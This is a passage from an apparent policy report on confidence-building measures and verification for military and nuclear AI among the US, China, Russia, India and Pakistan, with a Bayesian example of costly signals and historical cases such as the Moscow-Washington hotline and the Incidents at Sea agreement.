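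Staffing matters just as much. The company would know about the incident before the US government did, so the American official on duty would need a way to get facts from the company at night and to find out whether an American intelligence agency had been in the same network. A trade negotiator is badly placed to do either. Neither country has publicly said which office would run the channel.

Beijing might reply to an alert by asking for the model's logs, for the names of other systems it had entered, or for the company to switch it off. The September texts do not oblige Washington to answer. They also do not call on the side that receives an alert to refrain from retaliating while it investigates, though such restraint would be the main benefit in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and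 a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

Officials could do all of this without a treaty. They could agree on a one-page form stating which system was involved, when the incident began, whether it was ongoing, whether the sender believed it was an accident, and whom to call for more information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests, according to EconoTimes, that cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and such a form would be one example.

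The September texts neither include nor rule out military and nuclear AI. "AI incidents" could cover an armed drone that strays towards a Chinese base, and the original American proposal concerned threats to national security. But Bessent has described the channel as a way to report incidents involving each country's models, and 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily), in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), gave runaway AI agents as the example of the risks the hotline was for. The officials in charge deal with trade, and neither government has said that the dialogue will discuss early warning, nuclear command or the Lima sentence. A naval officer who lost a drone in the South China Sea would do better to use the existing military links, which include a defence telephone line agreed in 2008 and a 1998 maritime safety agreement.

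The new channel could still help to prevent a nuclear crisis. A commercial model that accidentally entered a military network could look like preparation for war, and an alert from the other government would offer a different explanation. Lonergan is right to judge the agreement as a CBM, since it restrains nobody's AI and has no means of enforcement. But it is an unfinished CBM, and it lacks the parts its users would need first.

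### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have more practice with nuclear CBMs than with AI policy. Under an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, most recently in 2026. They agreed in 1991 to notify each other of large military exercises, and in 2007 to report immediately any accident with nuclear weapons that could spread radiation or start a war. The heads of military operations in the two armies also have a hotline.

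The conflict of May 2025 tested these arrangements. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the fighting lasted four days. Both sides used drones on a scale new to the region. India's drones included the Israeli-made Harop, which can follow a radar's signals and dive into it. On 10 May Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop fighting.

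The hotline thus helped end the fighting but had not prevented it. It was less useful after the BrahMos accident of March 2022, because India did not use it promptly. India took two days to admit the mistake publicly, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

SIPRI's researchers have suggested an AI hotline between India and Pakistan. Suppose an Indian Harop drone on patrol struck a radar that also served Pakistan's nuclear forces. Pakistani officers would want to know whether an Indian commander had chosen the radar or the drone had followed a signal that its crew did not expect. India might have an honest answer but very little time to give it. A quick call between the armies could also establish whether a leader's alarming statement was real. During the 2025 fighting, a fake AI-generated video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft,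 and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim.

The two armies could provide this by putting a technical officer at each end of the existing hotline and practising with invented cases. This would probably work better than a separate line, because officers in a crisis will ring the number they already use, and a line that is unused in peacetime tends not to have knowledgeable staff. The armies could also extend the 2007 agreement to cover accidents with autonomous systems near nuclear sites. Neither change would reveal what software the nuclear forces use.

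The political obstacles are larger than the technical ones. After the killings in Kashmir, India put the 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers in abeyance, though the treaty had survived earlier wars. The two countries continued to exchange nuclear lists, which counts against the view that treaties are always harder to abandon than CBMs. India also plans against China, which supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons. Indian officials would have to assume that anything they told Pakistan about their AI might reach China, and China would give them nothing in return.

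### Why three is harder than two

The United States and Russia notify each other of missile launches, and so do Russia and China, but the United States and China have no standing agreement to do so. A three-way agreement would therefore only need to add notification between the United States and China, which makes it the most modest of the trilateral proposals. China did notify the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The Pentagon called this a step in the right direction and asked for a regular arrangement.

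Adding the missing link between the United States and China, without Russia, would provide most of the benefit of a three-way arrangement for missile tests. The argument for including all three is that an alert involving two countries can also affect the third. If Russia put its forces on alert and the United States responded, Chinese officers would see the American alert but not necessarily know its cause. They could learn through a three-way channel that it was not about China.

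However, the three states have very unequal forces. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. China cites this gap when it rejects three-way reductions. The gap is a weaker argument against notices, which don't reduce any arsenal. But a smaller force depends more on secrecy, and Chinese officials may worry that an agreement on notices will lead to talks on arsenal size.

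Disclosing information to two rivals also creates a risk that they will combine what they learn. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build an early-warning system, so an American official writing a statement on machine learning in early warning would have to consider what Russian and Chinese engineers could work out together. China and Russia have little to gain from notifying each other of underwater drones near Murmansk or the Chinese submarine base on Hainan, because the drones they worry about there are mainly American or allied. For AI at sea, two bilateral agreements with different lists of places would probably work better than one trilateral agreement.

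The end of New START in February 2026 increased the need for such contact. The treaty had limited the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also allowed 18 inspections a year until they stopped in 2020. Its expiry left both countries with no treaty limits on their arsenals. Trump wants a replacement that includes China.

On 19 November, the day he met Xi, Trump also met Xi and Putin together. They issued a four-point declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The last point repeats the P5's January 2022 statement against nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

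Lotz (2026) noted in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that the declaration has no timetable for the dialogue. The declaration also does not mention AI. The Chinese government's website published it 23 minutes after the account of the Trump-Xi meeting, which mentions AI but not nuclear weapons. Neither document contains a commitment on AI in nuclear forces.

Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin as saying that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level. If they do, launch notification is the obvious first subject, since each of the three already practises it with at least one of the others.

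American politics also favours a CBM over a treaty. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An agreement to exchange notices would not need a vote, although the next president could also drop it without one.

### The P5 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

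The P5 (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) have met on nuclear matters since Britain started the process in 2009. Their most tangible product is a glossary of nuclear terms, first published in 2015 under Chinese leadership. The five governments mean different things by nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and adding a few agreed entries on AI to the glossary would make later disclosures easier to compare.

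In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, proposed that the P5 notify one another of missile launches and commit to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear use. The five have not jointly adopted either idea. In 2024 China instead proposed a treaty in which the P5 would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The other four keep the option of first use. As this exchange shows, a common problem in the group is that a government asked for a small step on AI can reply with a large demand on doctrine that it knows the others will refuse.

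Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years and adopt conclusions by consensus. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed document, in 2022 because Russia objected to language about a Ukrainian nuclear power station. France, Britain and the United States used the 2022 conference to publish their promise on human control, which did not require anyone else's agreement. Publishing such promises is probably the best use of these conferences. The P5 could have made the promise jointly at the next conference, in New York in April and May 2026, but they did not. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so even a successful conference would leave out four nuclear-armed states.

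### Declarations and summits on military AI

By late 2024, 58 states, including France and Britain, had endorsed the American-led 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, but Russia, China and India had not. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and to make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

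The declaration no longer includes its original sentence on nuclear weapons, so it is mostly about conventional forces. It mainly brings together allies, who have the least need to reassure one another. Its practical benefit is that officials from endorsing states can compare how they test and supervise military AI, and might develop methods that rivals could later adopt.

The REAIM summits have had a wider membership. South Korea and the Netherlands started the series so that governments, companies and researchers could discuss military AI together. Its results for nuclear-armed states have got worse:

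- In The Hague in February 2023, some 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. The organisers did not invite Russia.
- In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the more specific Blueprint, but China did not.
- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text with 20 principles. France and Britain signed, while the United States and China both declined.

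The principles agreed in Spain were modest. They included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all accepted limits but none wants to accept them alone. This dilemma better explains why governments are reluctant to give up weapons than why they are reluctant to sign a non-binding text. Tension between Washington and its European allies, and the Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI, probably mattered as much.

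The commitments became slightly more demanding with each text, and the two states with the most advanced AI dropped out. The series therefore does not support the idea that governments can begin with vague principles and steadily make them more precise. However, Pakistan accepted the broad promise on human control in the Seoul text, which no bilateral negotiation had achieved.

### Votes at the United Nations

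The General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of the nuclear-armed states, so it is faster than a review conference but less able to change what those states do. Its resolutions on these subjects are not binding. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, drafted by South Korea and the Netherlands. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

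Russia has argued consistently across several votes that existing law is adequate and that the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva is the right place for the discussion. India made a similar argument about the forum when it joined Russia in opposing a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. China, Israel and North Korea abstained on that resolution, and the other four nuclear-armed states supported it. Russia and India may sincerely prefer Geneva because the diplomats there know the subject, but the group's consensus rule also gives them a veto that they do not have in New York.

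In 2025 the Assembly went further, calling for informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva and, on 1 December, adopting a separate resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The nuclear resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia both voted against it. The American vote is more surprising than the Russian one, because human control of nuclear use is already American policy. But a government can adopt a principle at home without agreeing that the Assembly may supervise it, and Kratsios's warning about "global governance" reflects a view the administration has also taken in other forums.

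A resolution puts governments on the record even if the nuclear-armed states vote against it, though it cannot produce a notice, a contact point or a description of an early-warning system. Diplomats commonly explain their votes, and a state that opposes a text on nuclear command has to give some account of its objections. Russia says little about AI in its nuclear forces, so such an explanation is a small disclosure that its rivals get without offering anything in return.

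### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The newest multilateral proposal comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

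The G20 is an unusual place to discuss the control of AI, but it has some advantages. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states are members, including India, which is not in the P5; Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not members. G20 leaders meet every year, and they can begin without settling who counts as a nuclear-weapon state.

The published outline does not mention nuclear weapons. Britain could propose a sentence on them, since it has its own policy of human political control, but G20 declarations depend on consensus and members have already struggled to agree on wars. The United States is another obstacle. Stan reports that it has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and BigGo Finance reports that Trump said in November he opposed strong regulation to control superintelligence.

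Incident disclosure is the measure most likely to overcome these objections, because the United States and China have already accepted it between themselves. If they ever agree on a reporting threshold and a form for their own channel, Britain could offer the same form to the other members. India could then use that procedure to report an AI accident to Pakistan without the two having negotiated it.

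## When a rival has reason to believe a disclosure

A Pakistani officer who received an Indian report of an AI accident would have to decide whether to believe it, because India would have every reason to send the same report if an Indian commander had ordered the attack on purpose. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when a liar can make it as easily as an honest speaker. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk.

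Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker benefits from the listener knowing the truth. Washington and Moscow generally believe each other's notices of missile tests, because neither gains from causing a panic and each can watch the missile fly. A promise that officers check every attack warning is harder to believe, because a state that no longer has them do so has just as much reason to make the promise, and nobody outside can watch the officers.

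### Four ways to make a promise expensive

A costly signal is a statement or act that is harder or more expensive for a state with bad intentions than for one with good intentions. This difference matters more than the total expense. A military parade, for example, is expensive but shows little about a state's intentions, because any rich state can hold one.

Scholars of international relations long recognised two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four to AI, with examples such as public commitments to test models and heavy investment in test facilities. The table adapts the four to nuclear forces.

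| Mechanism | When the state pays | Example | How a careless state could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow, or a law, that people must check every warning | Break the vow and bet that voters will not mind |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | An independent test centre for warning software | Build the centre and ignore its findings |
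| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, whatever it does later | Hosting foreign observers at an exercise every year | Behave well while the observers are there |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the money by behaving as promised | A second warning network with separate software, which saves trouble only if officers use it to catch false alarms | Leave the second network idle and accept the loss |

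Patell and Guest doubt that sunk or instalment costs would reassure a rival in the case they study. A state that planned to dominate others would gain more from being trusted than a peaceful state would, so it would accept these costs, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack. They see more promise in reducible costs, such as money that a state places in escrow and loses if it breaks its word, though they admit that governments have almost no experience with such schemes.

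Carelessness with warning software is an easier case. A careless state wants speed or savings, and fooling its rival does nothing to protect it from its own false alarms. It therefore has less reason than a would-be conqueror to spend money on a convincing imitation of care. But proof of care does not show that a state is peaceful, since an aggressive government could also run an excellent early-warning system and pass every test in the table.

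Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change, which is a problem in both cases. A signal shows what the current government wants, but a rival also has to worry about the next government. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security less than two years after it was issued. Voters may also forgive a leader who breaks a promise to an enemy, although Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment in which the prospect of public disapproval did make assurances more credible. Regular talks help a little, because each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence.

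### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much a disclosure should change a rival's mind. All the numbers in this example are invented. The rival's planners think there is a 20% chance that a state is careless, meaning that it lets AI pass attack warnings to its leaders without anyone checking them. Let *a* be the share of careless states that would make a particular disclosure and *b* the share of careful states that would. Once the planners see the disclosure, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the state is careless:

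0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

A rival might initially estimate a 20% chance that a state is careless. If 80% of careless states and 90% of careful ones would declare that humans are in control, a declaration lowers that estimate only to about 18%. A demonstration of test procedures, in which foreign officers watch a crew handle simulated attacks and false alarms, is much harder to fake. If 10% of careless states and 60% of careful ones would give such a demonstration, seeing one lowers the estimate from 20% to 4%.

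| What the rival sees | Careless states that would do this | Careful states that would do this | New estimate that the state is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration of human control | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| No declaration | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| A demonstration of test procedures | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| A refusal to give a demonstration | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Out of 100 such states, 20 would be careless and 80 careful. Of these, 18 careless states and 32 careful ones would refuse. Most of the states that refuse would therefore be careful ones with ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as not wanting foreigners near their radar screens. The planners would still be right to raise their estimate of the chance that a refusing state is careless from 20% to 36%.

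This follows because the demonstration is informative. Half of the 100 states would give one and half would not, and the average of 4% and 36% is the original 20%. If a disclosure would reassure a rival, its absence must worry the rival at least slightly.

Silence worries a rival more when more careful states give demonstrations. If 20% of careful states gave them, a refusal would raise the rival's estimate of the chance that a state is careless to 22%, compared with 69% if 90% did. The first state to hold demonstrations would barely increase suspicion of those that stay silent, but each further state would increase the pressure on the rest. Silence is also weaker evidence when a state has a known reason for it. Israel would not describe its nuclear warning procedures however good they were, so its silence about them is almost no evidence either way.

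The example assumes that the planners know roughly how honest and dishonest states behave, which is what suspicious people disagree about most. NIPP, a hawkish American think tank, holds that China favours arms control for AI partly "because Beijing intends to cheat". Anyone who believes this thinks a dishonest state is more likely than an honest one to offer an agreement, so for them *a* is larger than *b* and a Chinese offer is a reason to trust China less.

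### The trade-off between transparency and security

A refusal of this kind contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. He was hiding his own security arrangements. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Senior American officials concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded.

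Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from such cases. In their model one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Call the chance that the monitor would detect cheating *t*. It has to be high enough that cheating is not worth the risk, which sets a minimum, *t*min. But inspectors who see more of a country also learn more about how to attack it. Above some level, *t*max, the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. The two can reach an agreement only if:

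*t*min ≤ *t*max

If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the cheating. Agreement is harder when a weapon, like software, is small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look in more places and so learn about more than cheating.

A confidence-building measure sets no limit that a state could cheat on, but the state making it must still reveal enough to change its rival's estimate without revealing enough to help the rival attack. Britain faced this problem between the world wars, when it resisted inspections of its armed forces because they would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". It worried about its friends as well as its enemies, since France might have stopped trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

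Negotiators can sometimes find a way to verify compliance that reveals less about permitted weapons. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on more limited access, with a sensor at one Soviet factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that used neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

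The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what other secrets a disclosure could expose. It is mild for the first category of measures, national strategies and testing guidance, because civilians write most of these documents and publishing them puts few military secrets at risk. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in a 2026 paper that commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public, so governments can cite them in an agreement more easily than a classified programme. But these documents give a rival very little assurance, since the armed forces may not follow them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the related problem that a state can build weapons while claiming a peaceful purpose.

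For military uses, the trade-off between informing a rival and exposing a weakness varies with the measure. Publishing who must approve an autonomous weapon, or how many approvals and refusals there are each year, gives a rival almost nothing to exploit. A rival would learn more from data on how often a drone mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, or what it does when someone jams its radio, but could also use that data to fool the drone.

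The trade-off is worst in the nuclear category, especially for early warning, because a frightened rival and an attacker both want to know when the software fails. The imaginary Arvenian statement had this problem when it disclosed its rule that satellites and radars must both confirm an attack. Notices of exercises are much safer, because they reveal a date and an area that the rival would soon observe anyway. A guarantee that humans decide on launch is also safe to give, but a state could give it almost as easily if it were false. Perry World House observes that governments have found automated launch relatively easy to disavow, which is a good reason to give the disavowal little weight.

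### Why states wait

Disclosure may become harder once AI is part of a nuclear force, which is a reason to settle the rules early. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, a working paper revised in May 2026) explains why governments seldom do. A state that leads in a technology keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it. Its rivals do the same, so it cannot tell how fast they are catching up. While it believes it has a long lead, it sees no reason to accept limits. By the time it discovers a close follower, the technology is usually emerging or already deployed, and the leader is in a competition it cannot win.

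Canfil argues that early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted state that has reason to think its lead will be short. He supports this with a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and new data on early agreements since 1850. Perry World House cites his related 2026 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, "The Opacity Trap", on states' desire to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology.

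The argument is about limits, but it also applies well to transparency about nuclear AI. If states exchanged information about their progress, the leader would learn how small its lead was, but its fear of being copied prevents the exchange. Two governments could each learn how far the other had gone only after both had rebuilt their warning networks around machine learning. States could partly avoid this problem by disclosing what they do not do with AI, or how they test it, since such statements give a competitor little to copy.

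Perry World House thinks such obstacles are real but often overstated, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that keep changing for years rather than months. That is plausible for nuclear command systems, which governments replace over decades. But slow adoption makes it easier to put off talks, and delay carries its own risk. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), blames much of the danger in the race to human-level AI on the long, ambiguous period before anyone achieves it, when states are more likely to miscalculate.

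### Why nobody can simply inspect the code

Reading the code is the obvious way to check a claim about software, but Boulanin and colleagues thought no nuclear-armed state would allow it. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject it as too intrusive even for conventional drones. In a nuclear warning system, the code would show a rival which signals the software ignores.

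An inspection might not settle the question anyway. Missile inspectors measure physical things, and other experts can repeat their measurements. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, because research on the inner workings of trained models does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector could have a complete copy of a warning model and still be unable to predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar signal.

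The owner could also change the software after the inspectors left, and Altmann points out that engineers could upload a modified version quickly. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely. ICRAC (2018), a group of experts who campaign for limits on military robots, called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. Patell and Guest add that a rival would need to know there was no second, hidden system, which even a perfect inspection of the declared one would not show.

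Some researchers are more hopeful. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes that inspectors look only at the parts of a system that people are supposed to control, check whether any AI chips are connected to them, and use anti-tamper methods to keep the approved code in place. In a nuclear force, this might mean examining only the link between the warning and launch networks. This approach would not catch a small model running on an ordinary processor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technical checks that are not yet feasible. But their example is the inspection of data centres, and a government would be far more willing to admit foreigners to a data centre than to a command bunker.

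Altmann's own solution is to check afterwards. Each time a remotely operated weapon was used in an attack, its owner would record what the operator saw and did, and keep the recording. The owner would give an international body only a hash, a short code computed from the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash, but changing a single bit of the recording would produce a different hash. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, the body could ask for the recording and check whether it matched the hash. Altmann suggests that states could use the method as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

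Nuclear forces have no attacks to record, but a state could seal a record of every alarm, including what the officers saw, what they decided and how long they took. After replacing the sensors, it could release the records for days that the intermediary picked at random. This would prove that nobody had rewritten those records, but not that the state had sealed one for every alarm.

### Partial checks

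A rival that cannot inspect the software can still look for evidence that a careless state would have trouble producing. Demonstrations are the most direct kind, but the hosts can rehearse them, so the visitors should have some say in what happens. If the hosts prepared 200 simulated cases and the visitors chose ten on the day, the crew would have to be ready for all 200. The visitors would need to see only the crew, not the software's settings.

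Shared test methods would make written claims more precise. Boulanin and colleagues suggested that nuclear-armed states fund joint research on ways to certify that AI systems are safe. A government could still lie about its software passing a test, but if American and Chinese engineers had designed the test together, the other government would know what the claim meant, even without seeing the results.

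Observers at exercises can time reactions to help judge whether people are in control. Altmann and Kallenborn both treat reactions too fast for a person as a sign that a weapon is acting by itself, and Altmann also suggests watching for more groups of drones than the available operators could control. In a warning exercise, observers could note how long officers spend on each alarm and whether they ever reject one, since a crew that approves every alarm within two seconds is not checking them.

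Laws and budgets are useful evidence to a rival because governments write them mainly for domestic reasons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, urges Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal force. The paper covers military force in general, but a similar law for nuclear warning would constrain a president more than a speech would. Budgets can show whether a government is funding the safeguards it promised. In 2020 CSET used public budget data to study where the Pentagon was investing in autonomy and AI. A foreign analyst who did the same today would notice this year's request to cut the weapons-testing office's budget by two-thirds, and would trust promises about rigorous testing a little less.

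Leaks can be the most convincing evidence, because the government did not choose to release them. Much of what Iraq had hidden about its biological weapons came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. But nobody can plan on a leak, and an intelligence service can plant a false one.

Most of these checks work better on open societies. A Chinese analyst can read American budgets, laws and newspapers, while an American analyst has far fewer such sources on China and almost none on North Korea. American promises should therefore be easier to believe, because a lie is more likely to come out. But the United States has already made public much of what it might trade. Coe and Vaynman found the same imbalance in the Cold War, when Washington usually wanted inspections and Moscow usually resisted them.

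A neutral third party could reduce the imbalance by examining both sides and reporting only whether each claim was true. Both sides would have to trust it not to leak what it learned, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gives them reason to doubt it. A right to inspect also achieves little if no state uses it. The chemical weapons treaty authorises "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none has taken place. The biological weapons treaty has no formal verification, and members have violated it.

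### Deception

A state can use disclosures to deceive. It might claim that people check warnings when they do not, exaggerate what its software can do to deter an attack, or report a deliberate intrusion as an accident. In the worked example, if half of the careless states learned to stage a convincing demonstration, seeing one would lower the estimate only to 17%, barely further than a declaration would.

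Lies are most valuable just before a war, so a rival has most reason to distrust a disclosure in a crisis, which is also when it most needs one. Disclosures made in quiet years are more believable, because a liar would have to keep up the pretence for a long time at some expense. A good record helps but is not conclusive, because a state could send honest notices of minor exercises for ten years so that its rival believes a false one in the eleventh.

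### The case for secrecy

The case for secrecy about AI in nuclear forces is strong, and parts of it have no good answer. Supporters of transparency sometimes treat secrecy as a bad habit of military bureaucracies, and some of it is. Soviet leaders in the 1980s decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

A state cannot take back a disclosure. A promise can lapse when the government changes, but a rival that has learned how a warning system works will still know it after it gets a more aggressive leader. Because a rival's intentions can change, it is dangerous to share secrets with it as well as hard to believe its promises.

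Revealing a strength can be as risky as revealing a weakness. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a state may hide a military advantage, even at the risk of war, because an opponent that knew of it would find a countermeasure. A navy with software that hides its submarines unusually well would be foolish to explain how it works. If weak and strong states both have good reasons to stay silent, silence should be weaker evidence of carelessness than a suspicious rival thinks.

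Secrecy can also make up for a small arsenal. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's territory from the air. According to War on the Rocks, the plan promised Washington an intelligence windfall at a time when Soviet security depended on concealing weakness. If Moscow refused, Washington could call that proof of bad faith. A proposal for AI transparency from the best-equipped state may look much the same to Pakistan or China.

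Ambiguity can deter, too. An attacker that does not know how well a state's warning system works must allow that it may work well. Publishing the true error rate would remove that doubt. A government that fears an attack on its leaders might even want its enemy to suspect that retaliation is partly automatic.

Finally, a state may accept the drawbacks of disclosure and gain nothing. If the rival is as distrustful as NIPP, it will study the disclosure for weaknesses and dismiss the reassurance. A state that has published something every year also cannot quietly stop, because its silence would be alarming.

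These arguments for secrecy are close to decisive for the signals a warning model misses, the software's settings and what officers do when a sensor fails. They are weaker for whether a person checks each alarm, because an enemy gains little from knowing that someone does, and the owner wants the enemy to believe it. Hinting at automatic retaliation is the least defensible kind of ambiguity, since it could also lead a frightened rival to think that a software fault could start a war. Saddam probably kept silent about his weapons to protect himself from a coup, although his silence is the best-known example given of deliberate ambiguity. Coe and Vaynman report that a later study found no evidence that he meant to keep Iran guessing, and ample evidence against it.

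## What earlier measures and crisis exercises show

No rival nuclear powers are known to have exchanged detailed information about AI in their nuclear forces. The nearest evidence on such exchanges comes from older measures involving leaders, warships, armies and laboratories, and from a few crisis exercises and survey experiments.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington took more than 12 hours to process a message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) adds that Khrushchev and President Kennedy had to improvise awkward ways of bargaining. In June 1963 their governments agreed to open a direct link to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" (quoted in Miller, 2020). The link used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side had a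 written text to translate carefully, and operators tested it every hour.

Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in earnest in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. After Israel attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what it said was a mistake, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship and why. Soviet commanders who saw the jets heading towards Egypt might otherwise have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer.

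Leaders have also used the hotline to mislead. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in. Those troops had just killed the Afghan president. During the false alarm of September 1983, nobody in Moscow used the line. A call might not have helped, because an American president would have denied launching five missiles even if he had done so.

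Miller accepts that states can use hotlines to make threats but still considers them "an insurance policy worth having". The description is fair because hotlines cost little and are rarely needed.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the hotline is reserved for heads of government, and routine notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the system to cyberspace by linking their computer emergency teams, allowing the centres to relay questions about cyber incidents, and setting up a telephone line between senior security officials.

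The cyber link is the closest precedent for an AI incident channel such as the one Washington and Beijing announced in 2026. Its best-known use was on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Russia through the centres not to interfere in the American election. Moscow's reply was noncommittal, and WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails until the vote. The link delivered the warning quickly, but better communication does not stop deliberate operations like this one.

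An AI channel could copy the hotline's written messages and constant testing, but it could not ensure that the sender understands the incident. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and why, whereas a president whose software has misbehaved may not be able to explain it for days.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's paths, aimed guns at each other and scraped hulls. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. In 1972 the two navies agreed that ships following another navy's vessels must keep a safe distance, crews must not simulate attacks by pointing weapons, and captains must signal their manoeuvres. Naval officers also meet every year, with little publicity, to go through complaints.

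By the US Navy's count, dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not end them. It does not cover submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet one collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed. This resulted from a legal dispute between the governments rather than a misunderstanding between the captains.

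Michael Horowitz suggested an agreement for autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, at a 2021 event recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). A new agreement is needed because the 1972 text defines aircraft as crewed and a warship as a vessel with a crew under naval discipline. Its definition of aircraft therefore excluded the American Reaper drone that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in March 2023.

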